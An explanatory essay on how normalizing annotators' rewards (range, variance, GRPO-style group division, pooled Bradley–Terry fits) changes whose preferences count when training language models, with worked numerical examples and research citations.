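Cotton-Barratt and colleagues focus on a person who is unsure which of several moral theories is right, but they say their arguments are also relevant to comparisons between people. They propose that normalization should give each party an equal say and conclude that variance normalization does this best.

They argue against range normalization with an example. Sophie has a murderer at her door and could save her family by lying. She is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which outcomes range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory that forbids all lying. Range normalization makes a lie as bad on the second theory as going from the best outcome to the worst is on the first, and losing her family is a tiny fraction of that difference. Under range normalization, Sophie should therefore tell the murderer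 the truth, even if her confidence in the second theory were only 0.000001%.

Annotators can differ in the same way. Suppose Ana rates five of ten responses acceptable, worth 1, and five unacceptable, worth 0. Ben finds one response brilliant (1) and one terrible (0), and values four at 0.45 and four at 0.55. After range normalization, the gap between Ana's two groups is ten times the gap between Ben's two middling groups. After variance normalization, it is only 4.6 times as large, because Ben's standard deviation is 0.23 and Ana's is 0.5. Variance normalization therefore gives Ben more influence over ordinary choices than range normalization does, but it also makes the gap between his two extreme responses more than twice Ana's largest gap.

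Two formal arguments support this treatment. The first starts from someone who gives every response the same reward. This person doesn't affect which response has the highest total, so we can measure anyone's say by the straight-line distance from their rewards to the nearest list of equal rewards. For (1, 0, 0, 0), the nearest list is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), and the distance is √0.75, or about 0.87. For (0, 0, 1, 1), it is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the distance is 1. The people who like C and D therefore started with more say than the people who like A. For a fixed number of responses, this distance is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, so making the distances equal means making the standard deviations equal.

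The result depends on how we measure distance. If we use the largest change in any single reward, the same argument leads to range normalization. If we add up the absolute changes, we have to equalize each person's average distance from their median, and it would then take 21 people who like C and D to beat ten who like A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously correct. They note that it treats all directions alike, but the choice may be a matter of mathematical taste.

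The second argument uses the idea of voting power, a voter's chance of deciding an election when nothing is known about the other votes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also consider how much the voter gains by deciding it, and prove that only variance normalization makes this expected gain equal for everyone.

Near ties show roughly why. Suppose every pair of responses is equally likely to be nearly tied for first place. The probability that a small extra vote from Ana reverses the order of x and y is proportional to the gap between her rewards for them, since a larger gap can overcome a larger lead. If her vote does reverse the order, she gains that gap. Her expected gain is therefore proportional to the gap squared, and the average squared gap over all pairs is proportional to the variance of her rewards. In the 21-person example, someone who likes only A has a stake in three of the six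 pairs, and someone who likes C and D has a stake in four. Variance normalization compensates by making the squared gap 4/3 as large for the person who likes only A.

This argument is better than the first because it gives a purpose for an equal say. But it assumes that every near tie is equally likely, and real annotators' preferences are correlated. If nearly everyone dislikes A, someone who likes A will almost never decide the result, so equal variance won't give that person an equal expected gain. If the aim is to equalize only the chance of deciding the result, ignoring the size of the gain, the argument instead supports equalizing the average absolute gap between responses. The second group would then need 14 people to win. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about joint work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, is less confident than their article and says that the search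 for a principled rule in a certain sense failed. It also observes that any normalization that respects unanimous preferences is vulnerable to lying unless it makes one party a dictator.

### When people have different amounts at stake

All four rules set some measure of each person's utilities to the same fixed value, so they treat everyone as having the same amount at stake. Suppose a user asks which painkiller to take. Three of the four possible responses warn that the drug is dangerous for people with kidney disease, and the fourth is shorter because it omits the warning. Maya has healthy kidneys and very slightly prefers the short response. Joel has kidney disease. If we could measure both on one scale, Maya's utilities might be (0, 0, 0, 1) and Joel's (100, 100, 100, 0).

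Range normalization divides Maya's numbers by 1 and Joel's by 100, so her preference for brevity exactly cancels his interest in a warning that could keep him from being poisoned. Variance normalization also produces a tie. If a second person shares Maya's taste, the response without the warning wins. The fixed-sum rule is worse because it gives Maya a gap of 1 and Joel a gap of one third, so her preference outweighs his even without a second person.

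If a person is indifferent among all the options, their utilities have a range and standard deviation of zero. Normalizing would mean dividing by zero, so the usual practice is to leave such people out, as Alamdari and colleagues do. Maya's influence therefore jumps from none to full if she goes from indifference to even a faint preference.

With fitted rewards, range normalization can amplify a preference that doesn't exist. If an indifferent annotator compares two responses ten times by tossing a coin, the result will be 7 to 3 or more lopsided about a third of the time. Without normalization, a 7 to 3 split gives a modest reward gap of 0.85. If these are the only two responses, range normalization stretches that gap to 1, the same gap it gives an annotator who chose the same response all ten times. Normalization is meant to stop decisive annotators from dominating, and it does so partly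 by amplifying the random choices of indifferent ones.

Normalizing over many prompts helps in some cases. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favor equalizing the expected range or variance over all the decisions that might arise, because a party can then regard some decisions as more important than others. Alamdari and colleagues' formula has a similar effect. It divides by the distance between the returns of a person's best and worst policies, which for a language model answering separate prompts is the person's average range per prompt. Suppose there are 100 equally common prompts, and Joel cares only about the one on painkillers, while Maya has a gap of 1 on each. After normalization, both have an average range of 1, so Joel's gap on the painkiller prompt counts for 100 times Maya's. But this works only because Joel is indifferent about the other 99. If he depended on the language model for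 medical advice every day and Maya used it for amusement, he would have more at stake overall, and normalization would remove that difference.

Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that if utility only represents the strength of preferences, the 0–1 scale is the only way to compare it between people. On that view, nobody could say that Joel has more at stake overall, because there would be no scale for measuring the difference. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think Hausman is wrong because other statistical rules exist. Most people would also be more confident that kidney failure is worse than a long answer than they would be in any of the premises that imply otherwise.

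A better reply is that normalization isn't meant to measure welfare. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three purposes it could have. It might describe how people's utilities really compare. It might be a fair way to combine preferences even if some people's are stronger, so that a "utility monster" with enormous desires can't always get its way. Or it might offer an equitable compromise where there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger. Joel's case is a counterexample only to the first. For the other two, normalized rewards resemble votes. We don't usually say an election mismeasures anything when it gives equal votes to someone whose livelihood depends on the result and someone who barely cares.

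This reply works better for annotators than for moral theories. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and that objection doesn't apply to annotators, who are people. But a developer who trains a language model on normalized rewards to give annotators equal influence, in some specified sense, can't also claim that the model does people the most good. The reply also doesn't justify giving Maya any say over a warning that only Joel needs. Democracies protect some interests from majority votes, and a developer could similarly require the warning regardless of the totals. That requirement would rest on a judgment that Joel's interest is more serious, which is an interpersonal comparison.

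### Averaging people's priorities for heart transplants

A recent study shows how easily this choice can pass as a technical detail. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people what a system for allocating donor hearts should achieve. Participants compared hypothetical policies rather than patients. Each question showed the overall results of two policies on six objectives, including years of life gained per donor heart, survival on the waiting list, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups and the distance hearts travel. Participants could prefer either policy or say it was too close to call. An algorithm used each person's answers, to about 40 questions on average, to estimate how much weight they put on each objective. The 26 participants came from academic communities,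 and more than half had doctorates.

The answers determine only the ratios between a person's six weights. Zilberstein and colleagues describe two ways to fix the scale: making the weights sum to 1, or making their squares sum to 1, which gives every person's weight vector a length of 1. They call the two equivalent, which is true for one person. To combine people, they average the unit-length vectors, and they mention that weights summing to 1 could be averaged instead.

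The two averages generally differ. The individual weights are unpublished, but two hypothetical participants can illustrate the difference. One cares only about years of life gained, and the other cares equally about all six objectives.

| | Years of life gained | Each of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| First person, either rule | 1 | 0 |
| Second person, equal length | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| Second person, equal sum | 0.167 | 0.167 |
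| Average, equal length | 0.704 | 0.204 |
| The same average, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Average, equal sum | 0.58 | 0.08 |

Suppose one policy improves years of life gained by a tenth of its scale, and another improves each of the other five objectives by a tenth of theirs. The second policy scores higher, 0.059 to 0.041, if each person's weight vector is scaled to the same length, but the first scores higher, 0.058 to 0.042, if each person's weights are scaled to the same sum. Equal lengths favor people who spread their weight across many objectives, because the second person's six weights then add up to 2.45 and the first person's add up to 1.

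Giving everyone's weights the same sum is a form of range normalization, and giving everyone's list of weights the same length is a form of variance normalization. Zilberstein and colleagues put each objective on a scale from 0 to 1. If all six objectives could move independently over that scale, the difference between a person's best and worst outcomes would equal the sum of their weights, so equal sums would mean equal ranges. If the objectives varied independently and by the same amount, the variance of a person's utility would be proportional to the squared length of their list, so equal lengths would mean equal variances. But real policies don't move the objectives independently. For example, a policy that sends hearts farther may save more years of life. Neither rule therefore equalizes people's ranges or variances over the policies that hospitals could adopt.

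The reported average weights are 0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list and 0.04 for distance. Zilberstein and colleagues used the combined weights to train an allocation policy and tested it on a simulation of transplants in 2019. The policy achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US rules. Both percentages are based on the participants' averaged utility function, so a different normalization could change them as well as the policy.

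## Which responses the normalization is computed over

"Equal variance" has no definite meaning until we specify which responses the variance is computed over. In the example with 21 people, each person's standard deviation was computed over the four responses under consideration. A language model can write far more than four responses to a prompt, so a developer has to choose a *reference set*, meaning the responses and their frequencies used to compute a range, mean or standard deviation. Changing the reference set can change the winner even if everyone's preferences and the normalization rule stay the same.

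### Copies and terrible responses

Ten people valued only A and eleven valued only C and D, and under variance normalization A won by 23.1 to 22. Suppose we add a reworded copy of A. Each group now likes two of the five responses, so both groups have a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.49. A scores 10/0.49 = 20.4 and C scores 11/0.49 = 22.5, so C wins. Adding a copy of B, which nobody likes, would instead have increased A's lead, and A would have won by 25 to 22.5.

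Near-copies are common because language models write many of the responses that annotators compare and often give the same answer in different words. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that near-copies can also change the rewards that the standard fitting method learns. They address this by giving less weight to responses that resemble others in the data. Here, if A and its copy each had half the usual weight, the standard deviations would return to 0.433 and 0.5, and A would win again.

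The remedy requires a way to measure how similar two responses are. Procaccia and colleagues suggest using the distance between a language model's numerical representations of them, and they count responses as near-copies only if every annotator also values them about equally. Two dosage instructions that differ by one digit might have similar representations, but annotators might value them very differently.

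Adding copies of a response doesn't affect range normalization, because it doesn't change anyone's highest or lowest value. Adding an extreme response can. Suppose Ana values x at 1 and y at 0, and Ben values them the other way round, so the two responses tie. The developer then adds z, which Ana values at −9 and Ben values at 0, the same as x. Ana's range grows from 1 to 10, so her normalized gap between x and y shrinks from 1 to 0.1, while Ben's stays at 1. Offsetting Ben in the choice between x and y would now take ten people like Ana, even if nobody wants the model to write z.

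A range is the same whether z appears once or a thousand times, but a standard deviation depends on how often z appears. If z makes up one response in a thousand, and x and y share the rest equally, variance normalization reduces Ana's gap only from 2 to 1.7.

### Who controls the set

| Reference set | Who controls it | What changes during training |
|---|---|---|
| All conceivable responses | Nobody, except by deciding how to count them | Nothing |
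| Responses in the dataset | Whoever writes the prompts and supplies the responses | Nothing, but the model's own responses drift away from the set |
| Samples from the starting model | The developer, by choosing the model and the prompts | Nothing, with the same drift |
| Samples from the model being trained | Nobody directly, since they depend on earlier training | The frequencies, and with them everyone's weight |
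| Achievable policies | The developer, by limiting how far training can go | Nothing, if the limits stay fixed |

Normalizing over all conceivable responses gives more weight to people who are hard to please, because nearly all of those responses are gibberish, though this set seems the most neutral. If one person values two sensible responses at 10 and 9 and gibberish at 0, range normalization leaves a gap of 0.1 between the sensible ones. For someone who finds the second response as useless as gibberish, the gap is 1. A developer would also have to trust the reward model's scores for text unlike anything the annotators judged.

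A dataset contains more realistic responses, but many people influence what goes into it. Procaccia and colleagues note that crowdworkers for Anthropic could talk to language models about any topic they liked. Luck also matters if the developer computes each annotator's range over only the responses that annotator judged, because someone who happened to see one awful response would lose influence, as Ana did.

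In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) combined several rewards for medical answers, such as rewards for correctness and formatting. Before reinforcement learning, they had the starting model answer a set of prompts and recorded each reward's mean and standard deviation. They normalized with these fixed figures throughout training, because statistics from a changing model fluctuate sharply in the early stages and make training unstable. Their rewards represent objectives, but a developer could normalize rewards for different people in the same way.

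They also cap each normalized reward, for example at five standard deviations from the mean. Joel needed the painkiller warning. If the starting model omits it from one answer in a hundred, an answer without it lies about ten standard deviations below his mean reward. The cap raises its reward to five below, which cuts his objection roughly in half. People who object to something rare are the most likely to lose influence this way.

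If the normalization is computed over samples from the model being trained, the winner can change during training. Nobody in the group of 21 likes B, so training makes B rarer. If A, C and D remain equally common, A has the higher total until B falls below about 15% of the samples, and then C does. Once B has disappeared, both groups have a standard deviation of 0.47 and C wins by 23.3 to 21.2. If the statistics had been frozen at the start, A would have stayed ahead throughout.

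Xu and colleagues also tried to keep the rewards' contributions equal throughout training by constantly adjusting their weights. Easy objectives such as formatting improved first and lost weight. The model then forgot them, and their weight rose again. Some rewards collapsed. The researchers switched to a scheme that, among other things, reduces a reward's weight if it is correlated with the others. This makes sense for several overlapping format checks, but it would be a mistake to apply it to people. Eleven people with identical preferences, uncorrelated with anyone else's, would each get a weight of 1/11, so together they would count as one person.

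### Policies within reach of training

Alamdari and colleagues normalize by the distance between a person's best and worst policies. For a language model, that distance depends on which policies are achievable. If training could produce any policy, each of the 21 people could get a model that always gave them what they like or one that never did. Every range would then be 1, and C and D would win, as they did under ordinary range normalization.

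In practice, the usual penalty keeps training fairly close to the starting model. If β in the training formula is small, training on one person's rewards raises their average reward by about β·sd², where sd is the standard deviation of their rewards over the starting model's samples. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model is about β²·sd²/2. If the developer limits this divergence to a small amount K, the most the person can gain is therefore about

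√(2K) · sd

and the most they can lose is about the same. The distance between their best and worst achievable policies is then proportional to their standard deviation. Range normalization over policies near the starting model is therefore almost the same as variance normalization over that model's samples. If the starting model writes the four responses equally often, A wins.

The purpose of variance normalization is then to count two people's gains as equal when each is the same fraction of what a small amount of training could do for that person. A person's weight also depends on the starting model. If the model already meets someone's wishes almost every time, their utility has a small standard deviation, so the few responses that fail them get a large weight.

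### One prompt or many

A developer can normalize each person's rewards separately for every prompt, or use one scale for all prompts. For example, an assistant might answer equal numbers of medical and cooking questions, with two possible styles for each. Ines and Tom prefer opposite styles on both topics. Ines's rewards for the two styles differ by 9 on medical questions and by 1 on cooking questions, while Tom's differ by 1 on medical questions and by 9 on cooking questions.

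Normalizing within each prompt sets all four gaps to 1, so both choices are ties. If coin tosses settle them, each person's expected gain is half of 9 plus half of 1, or 5. If the developer instead divides each person's rewards by the sum of their two gaps, Ines has a gap of 0.9 against Tom's 0.1 on medicine, and the gaps are reversed on cooking. Each person then gets their preferred response on the topic they care about more, and gains 9.

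Ines and Tom would therefore both prefer a scale that covers all prompts. Normalizing within each prompt prevents this kind of trade because it erases how much a person cares about one topic compared with another. It gives both people an equal say on every prompt, but it can violate the unanimity premise of Harsanyi's theorem.

Each prompt's rewards contain their own arbitrary constant, which can distort a single scale used for all prompts. The variance over all responses is the average variance within prompts plus the variance of the prompts' averages, and same-prompt comparisons don't determine the second part. Suppose Tom's fitted rewards are 1 and −1 on each of two prompts, so his standard deviation is 1. Adding 10 to the second prompt's rewards would raise his standard deviation to 5.1 and cut his weight to about a fifth. Subtracting each prompt's average before computing the standard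 deviation removes the constants.

Annotators could also compare responses to different prompts, which would link the constants. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) see no inherent advantage in the usual practice of comparing responses to a single prompt, and they argue on theoretical grounds for comparisons across prompts. Such comparisons might still not show which topic matters more to someone. An annotator who picks a recipe over legal advice may only mean that the recipe is a better answer to its question. Asking the annotator to choose between two assistants, one better at medicine and the other better at cooking, would test which topic matters more to them more directly.

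### Dividing by the spread of a sampled group

A widely used training algorithm normalizes within each prompt. It is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used it to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each prompt, the model being trained writes a group of responses, and each response receives an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

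The normalization is computed over a few of the model's current responses to one prompt. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

If the developer has already combined everyone's preferences into a single reward, the division changes how much each prompt counts but not which response to a prompt does best. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this reweighting a "question-level difficulty bias". For rewards that are either 0 or 1, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that an improvement on a prompt with success rate p gets a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), so the prompts that count most are those where the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. The same formula gave extra influence to people with one rare favorite.

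Reward models trained on comparisons give more varied scores, but dividing by the standard deviation still makes every prompt contribute the same variance. A prompt where the wrong answer could poison someone then counts no more than one where the choice is between two greetings. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of a model's responses. Its explanation is that when rewards are noisy and close together, dividing by their small standard deviation amplifies the noise.

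When there are several rewards, each one's influence on training depends on whether the developer adds them before or after dividing by the standard deviation. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the rewards are added first and are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage is its own standard deviation divided by that of the total. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has almost no effect on training. If the developer divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding, both correlations are 0.71, and rescaling either reward makes no difference.

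Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more. Under ordinary GRPO, a small Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs, a simple English paraphrase, scored 0.99 for readability. Another language model preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's 35.6% of the time under ordinary GRPO, and 68.8% of the time with separate normalization. Both rewards scored the same translation, so changing their scales changed the text that everyone would read. The same would happen with rewards for two people who share a language model.

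Group size also affects the advantages. In a group of two, their size is the same however large the gap between the rewards, because both responses are equally far from the mean and the standard deviation is proportional to that distance. In *GDPO*, a study from Nvidia, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out that total rewards of 0 and 1 and total rewards of 0 and 2 both give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. Their method normalizes each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then rescales the totals over many prompts. If two rewards both favor the second response, its advantage before the final rescaling is 1.41 instead of 0.71.

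If those rewards represented people, normalizing over a group of two responses would amount to majority rule. Everyone who preferred one response to the other would have one vote, however strongly they felt. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) likewise finds that GRPO with groups of two corresponds to learning from pairwise comparisons.

This can change the result for the 21 people. If the model writes the four responses equally often and the groups are very large, A still wins. In a group of two that contains A and C, C wins by 11 votes to 10. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) finds that, for groups of intermediate size, the distortion from dividing does not steadily grow or shrink as the group gets larger. In one test with a bonus for diverse answers, dividing shifted the balance between two answers by up to 0.19. Engineers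 usually choose the group size based on cost and stability, so they may not realize that it also affects how much intensity counts.

Some developers have dropped the division. Liu and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2 and a variant called Dr. GRPO, which both subtract the group mean without rescaling the rewards. This preserves differences in intensity between prompts. But if the developer had fitted separate rewards for different people, omitting the division would also preserve the extra weight of those who choose with less noise.

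### Apple's personalized version

Apple researchers replaced the sampled group with a longer history. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, first sort users into clusters that are supposed to have similar preferences. For each cluster p, they keep a running mean μ_p and standard deviation σ_p of all the rewards seen so far in training. The advantage of a response with reward R is then

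(R − μ_p) / σ_p

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If μ_G and σ_G are the mean and standard deviation of the responses sampled for the current prompt, we can split R − μ_p into (R − μ_G) + (μ_G − μ_p). This gives

new advantage = (σ_G/σ_p) × GRPO advantage + (μ_G − μ_p)/σ_p

For example, suppose a cluster's past rewards have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the responses to the current prompt have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A response that scores 0.75 has a GRPO advantage of 1. Its new advantage is 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 = 0.75.

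The first term partly restores a distinction that GRPO removes, by giving more weight to prompts whose responses differ a lot, by the cluster's usual standards, than to prompts whose responses hardly differ. The second term shifts the advantages of all responses to a prompt by the same amount. This changes individual training steps but has almost no effect on their average direction, because the model's probabilities must add up to one.

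Wang and colleagues motivate the method with three clusters of prompts, on which the model succeeds 90%, 10% and 50% of the time. The average size of a GRPO advantage is 0.6 for the first two and 1.0 for the third, and they say their method corrects this imbalance. But if every prompt in a cluster has the same success rate, the cluster's past rewards have the same mean and standard deviation as the rewards in a large sampled group, so the new formula gives the same 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0. The two methods give different results only if prompts within a cluster differ, if the groups are small, or if the model has changed since the past rewards were collected.

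Under the last of these, a cluster loses weight as the model learns to serve it better, because the history counts all past rewards equally and rising rewards therefore increase σ_p. If a cluster's rewards averaged 0.2 in the first half of training and 0.8 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each half, σ_p would be 0.32. Differences between current responses would then count for about a third as much as they would if only recent rewards set the scale.

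The main test used MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings. The researchers sorted users into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation, and trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to pick the film each user watched next from four options. It was right 65.77% of the time with the new method and 63.79% with standard GRPO. In a separate comparison, the new method scored 75.66% and standard GRPO 71.90%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served clusters was slightly smaller with the new method (11.3 points, compared with 12.5). Accuracy was 72.99% with everyone in one cluster and 72.03% with users assigned to clusters at random, so most of the improvement depended on meaningful clusters.

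These results don't show how to choose one response for people who disagree. The model is given each user's profile and viewing history, so it can recommend a war film to one person and a comedy to another. Rescaling a cluster's rewards changes how much the model learns from that cluster, and because a single network has limited capacity, fitting one cluster better can mean fitting another worse. But satisfying one user doesn't require giving another the wrong film. In the translation experiment, by contrast, both rewards applied to the same text.

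### Scoring responses by their chance of winning

Another approach replaces rewards with probabilities. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses a few of a person's comparisons to infer a list of numbers that describes their preferences. The reward model takes this list as an extra input, so it can give the same response different rewards for different people. The researchers found that the rewards were on vastly different scales for different people, which made it harder to train the model and to tell where people really disagreed.

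Poddar and colleagues therefore score each response by its average chance of beating the other responses in the data, according to the person's own fitted Bradley–Terry model. They consider these probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, appropriately scaled, but the scores don't give everyone equal weight. For example, the reference set might contain only two responses, with each also compared with itself. A person whose fitted gap between the two is 1 then gives them scores of 0.62 and 0.38, while someone with a gap of 10 gives them 0.75 and 0.25. The second person's preference counts about twice as much as the first's, instead of ten times.

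The method is a compromise between raw rewards and ranks. Scores are roughly proportional to the fitted rewards for very noisy choosers, while for people who choose without any noise, a score depends only on how many responses in the set rank lower, as in a Borda count. In Ana's case, adding the terrible response z reduces the difference between her scores for x and y from 0.23 to 0.15. Range normalization reduces the difference much more. Making z even worse would hardly change Ana's scores for x and y, but adding many more responses like z would shrink the difference between them further, because x and y would both beat almost everything in the set.

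The winning-chance scores worked better than the alternatives Poddar and colleagues tried in a simulated maze where users wanted an agent to reach different goals. One alternative divided each person's rewards by their average over a batch of situations. Poddar and colleagues call the results catastrophic and blame biased estimates, and the arbitrary constant in the rewards may be part of the reason. Rewards of 3 and −1 have an average of 1, so dividing by it changes nothing. Subtracting 2 from both gives 1 and −3, which predict the same choices but have an average of −1, so dividing by it reverses their order. Another alternative, dividing by the maximum reward, worked about as well as the winning-chance scores in a task where a robot arm moved a box, but worse in the maze.

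As in Apple's experiments, the trained policy knew which user it was serving, so better scaling helped it learn several behaviors rather than choose one behavior for users who disagreed. A developer could also add up the winning chances across users to train a single model for everyone. Each person's influence would then depend on which responses were in the dataset, and anyone able to add responses could change that influence without changing anyone's preferences.

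## Whose preferences count in a pooled reward model

Most developers fit one *pooled* reward model to everybody's comparisons, as if a single person had made all the choices. They have no separate rewards for each annotator, so they have nothing to normalize. Some annotators still influence the model more than others. An annotator's *implicit weight* depends on how decisively they choose, how many pairs they judge and which pairs they see, and usually nobody has decided what those weights should be.

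### Seventy people against thirty

Suppose 70 out of 100 people prefer the first of two responses by 1 unit of utility, and the other 30 prefer the second by 10. Suppose also that these utilities are on the same scale and everyone has choice noise of 1. The average difference in utility, first minus second, is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so the second response is better on average.

Members of the majority pick the first response 73% of the time, and members of the minority practically never do. If everyone compares the two responses once, the expected share of choices for the first is

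0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.00005 = 0.512

The pooled model therefore gives the first response a reward about 0.05 higher than the second. If β in the training formula is 1 and the two responses start out equally likely, training makes the first about 5% more likely than the second. A reward difference of −2.3 would have made the second ten times as likely as the first.

The example follows one by Aouad and colleagues, who point out that the first response wins no matter how strongly the 30% prefer the second. A member of the minority with a gap of 10 already picks the second response 99.995% of the time, so a gap of 1,000 would barely change the data. The average loss to the population therefore has no upper limit.

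The minority still affects the result. We can measure each person's pull on it by how far their chance of picking a response is from 50%. Each member of the majority pulls by 0.23 toward the first response, and each member of the minority pulls by 0.50 toward the second. The totals are 16.2 and 15.0, so the first response wins. Each minority member thus has about twice the pull of a majority member, although their utilities would justify ten times as much. With a majority of 68 instead of 70, the second response would have won.

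A developer who fitted separate rewards and added them would get −2.3 per person and choose the second response. That choice is right if the minority cares ten times as much. But the data would look the same if everyone's preference had a strength of 1 and the minority's choices had a tenth of the noise. The average difference would then be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in favor of the first response, so the pooled model would be right.

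### Deriving the weights

With many pairs, a person's influence on the pooled model varies from pair to pair, and it is less obvious what the model averages. Aouad and colleagues give a formula for the case in which utility is a linear function of a response's features, such as its length or accuracy. Person i's coefficients on the features form the list c_i, and d lists the first response's features minus the second's. Person i's utility difference between the two responses is c_i·d, the sum of the feature differences, each multiplied by i's coefficient for that feature. Person i picks the first response with probability σ(c_i·d), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model.

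The developer fits one list of coefficients, b, to everyone's choices. At the best fit, no small change to b reduces the total penalty. With unlimited data, this requires

average of σ(b·d)·d = average of σ(c_i·d)·d

where the left side averages over pairs and the right side averages over pairs and people. In other words, the fitted model has to reproduce the observed choice frequencies after we weight each pair by its feature differences.

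The logistic function stands between the coefficients on the two sides, so we can't read b off directly. Aouad and colleagues get around this by assuming that the feature differences follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution centered on zero. They can then use a result called Stein's lemma. In its simplest form, it holds that if z is a standard normal variable and g is a smooth function, the average of g(z)·z equals the average slope of g. Applying the lemma to both sides replaces σ with its slope σ′ and moves the coefficients outside. (Both sides also pick up the same matrix of feature covariances, which cancels.) The result is

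(average of σ′(b·d)) · b = average of w_i·c_i

where w_i is the average of σ′(c_i·d) over all pairs. The factor in front of b is a positive number, so b points in the same direction as the weighted average of people's coefficients, with weights w_i.

The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the first response. This is also the variance of a single choice. It is 0.25 when p is 50%, about 0.10 when p is 88%, and about 0.01 when p is 99%. The weight w_i is therefore the average variance of a person's choices, which is largest for people who are always close to indifferent.

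An example in Aouad and colleagues' appendix has two equally common types of people and two independent features with the same spread, here called detail and humor. Nadia, who is one type, has coefficients of 2 for detail and −1 for humor. Paul, who is the other, has 0 and 1. Their average coefficients are 1 for detail and 0 for humor. Nadia's larger coefficients make her choices less variable, so her weight is lower, at 0.141 compared with Paul's 0.207. The weighted coefficients add up to 0.28 for detail and 0.07 for humor. The pooled model therefore rewards humor almost a quarter as much as detail, even though the average coefficient for humor is 0.

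### Strong preferences level off

Under Aouad and colleagues' own assumption of normally distributed features, the product w_i·c_i does not go to zero as c_i grows, because c_i grows as fast as the weight w_i shrinks. They claim that it does, and that pooled training therefore ignores the most decisive people.

To see why, let D_i be the standard deviation of person i's utility differences over the compared pairs. Even a very decisive person is nearly indifferent about some pairs, and almost all of the variance in that person's choices comes from those pairs. Doubling D_i roughly halves the share of pairs with a difference small enough to leave the choice in doubt. For large D_i, the weight is approximately

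w_i ≈ 1/(√(2π)·D_i) ≈ 0.40/D_i

so doubling all of a person's coefficients halves the weight, and the product stays the same. Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, prove a bound that shrinks at the same rate. In a model with normally distributed features, the average chance that a person picks the response they value less is at most 0.80/D_i. The variance of a choice can't exceed the chance of the less likely option, so this is also a ceiling on w_i.

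The table shows how much people with different values of D_i contribute to a pooled fit and to a sum of separately fitted rewards. Each contribution is measured by the standard deviation of the reward differences it produces.

| D_i | Weight w_i | Contribution to pooled fit (w_i × D_i) | Contribution to sum of separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.236 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.21 | 1 |
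| 2 | 0.151 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.075 | 0.38 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.39 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.40 | 100 |

Someone with a D_i of 10 has ten times the influence of someone with a D_i of 1 in the sum of separate rewards, but only 1.9 times as much in the pooled fit. Raising D_i from 10 to 100 multiplies a person's influence on the sum by ten, but increases their influence on the pooled fit by less than 2%.

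Multiplying a person's coefficients by 0.40/D_i amounts to dividing their rewards by a standard deviation. If all annotators are decisive, a pooled fit is therefore close to variance normalization, with the compared pairs as the reference set. If all annotators are close to indifferent on every pair, everyone's weight is near 0.25, and the pooled fit points in the same direction as the sum of their separate rewards. Real annotators presumably fall between these extremes, so the pooled model mixes two rules that most developers would want to choose between.

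The cap has the same merits and drawbacks as variance normalization. It stops a careful annotator from dominating just by being consistent. It also limits the influence of someone like Joel, who needed the warning about kidney disease, because his choices look the same as those of a careful person with a mild preference. The exact figures assume normally distributed features, which real text won't have, but influence levels off without that assumption. The example with two responses had only one pair to compare, and each person's influence still stopped at one half.

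### How many pairs each person judges

The training program adds up penalties over comparisons, so an annotator who judges twice as many pairs has twice the weight. If Nadia judges twice as many pairs as Paul, the weighted coefficient for humor is −2 × 0.141 + 0.207 = −0.08, and the pooled model penalizes humor instead of rewarding it.

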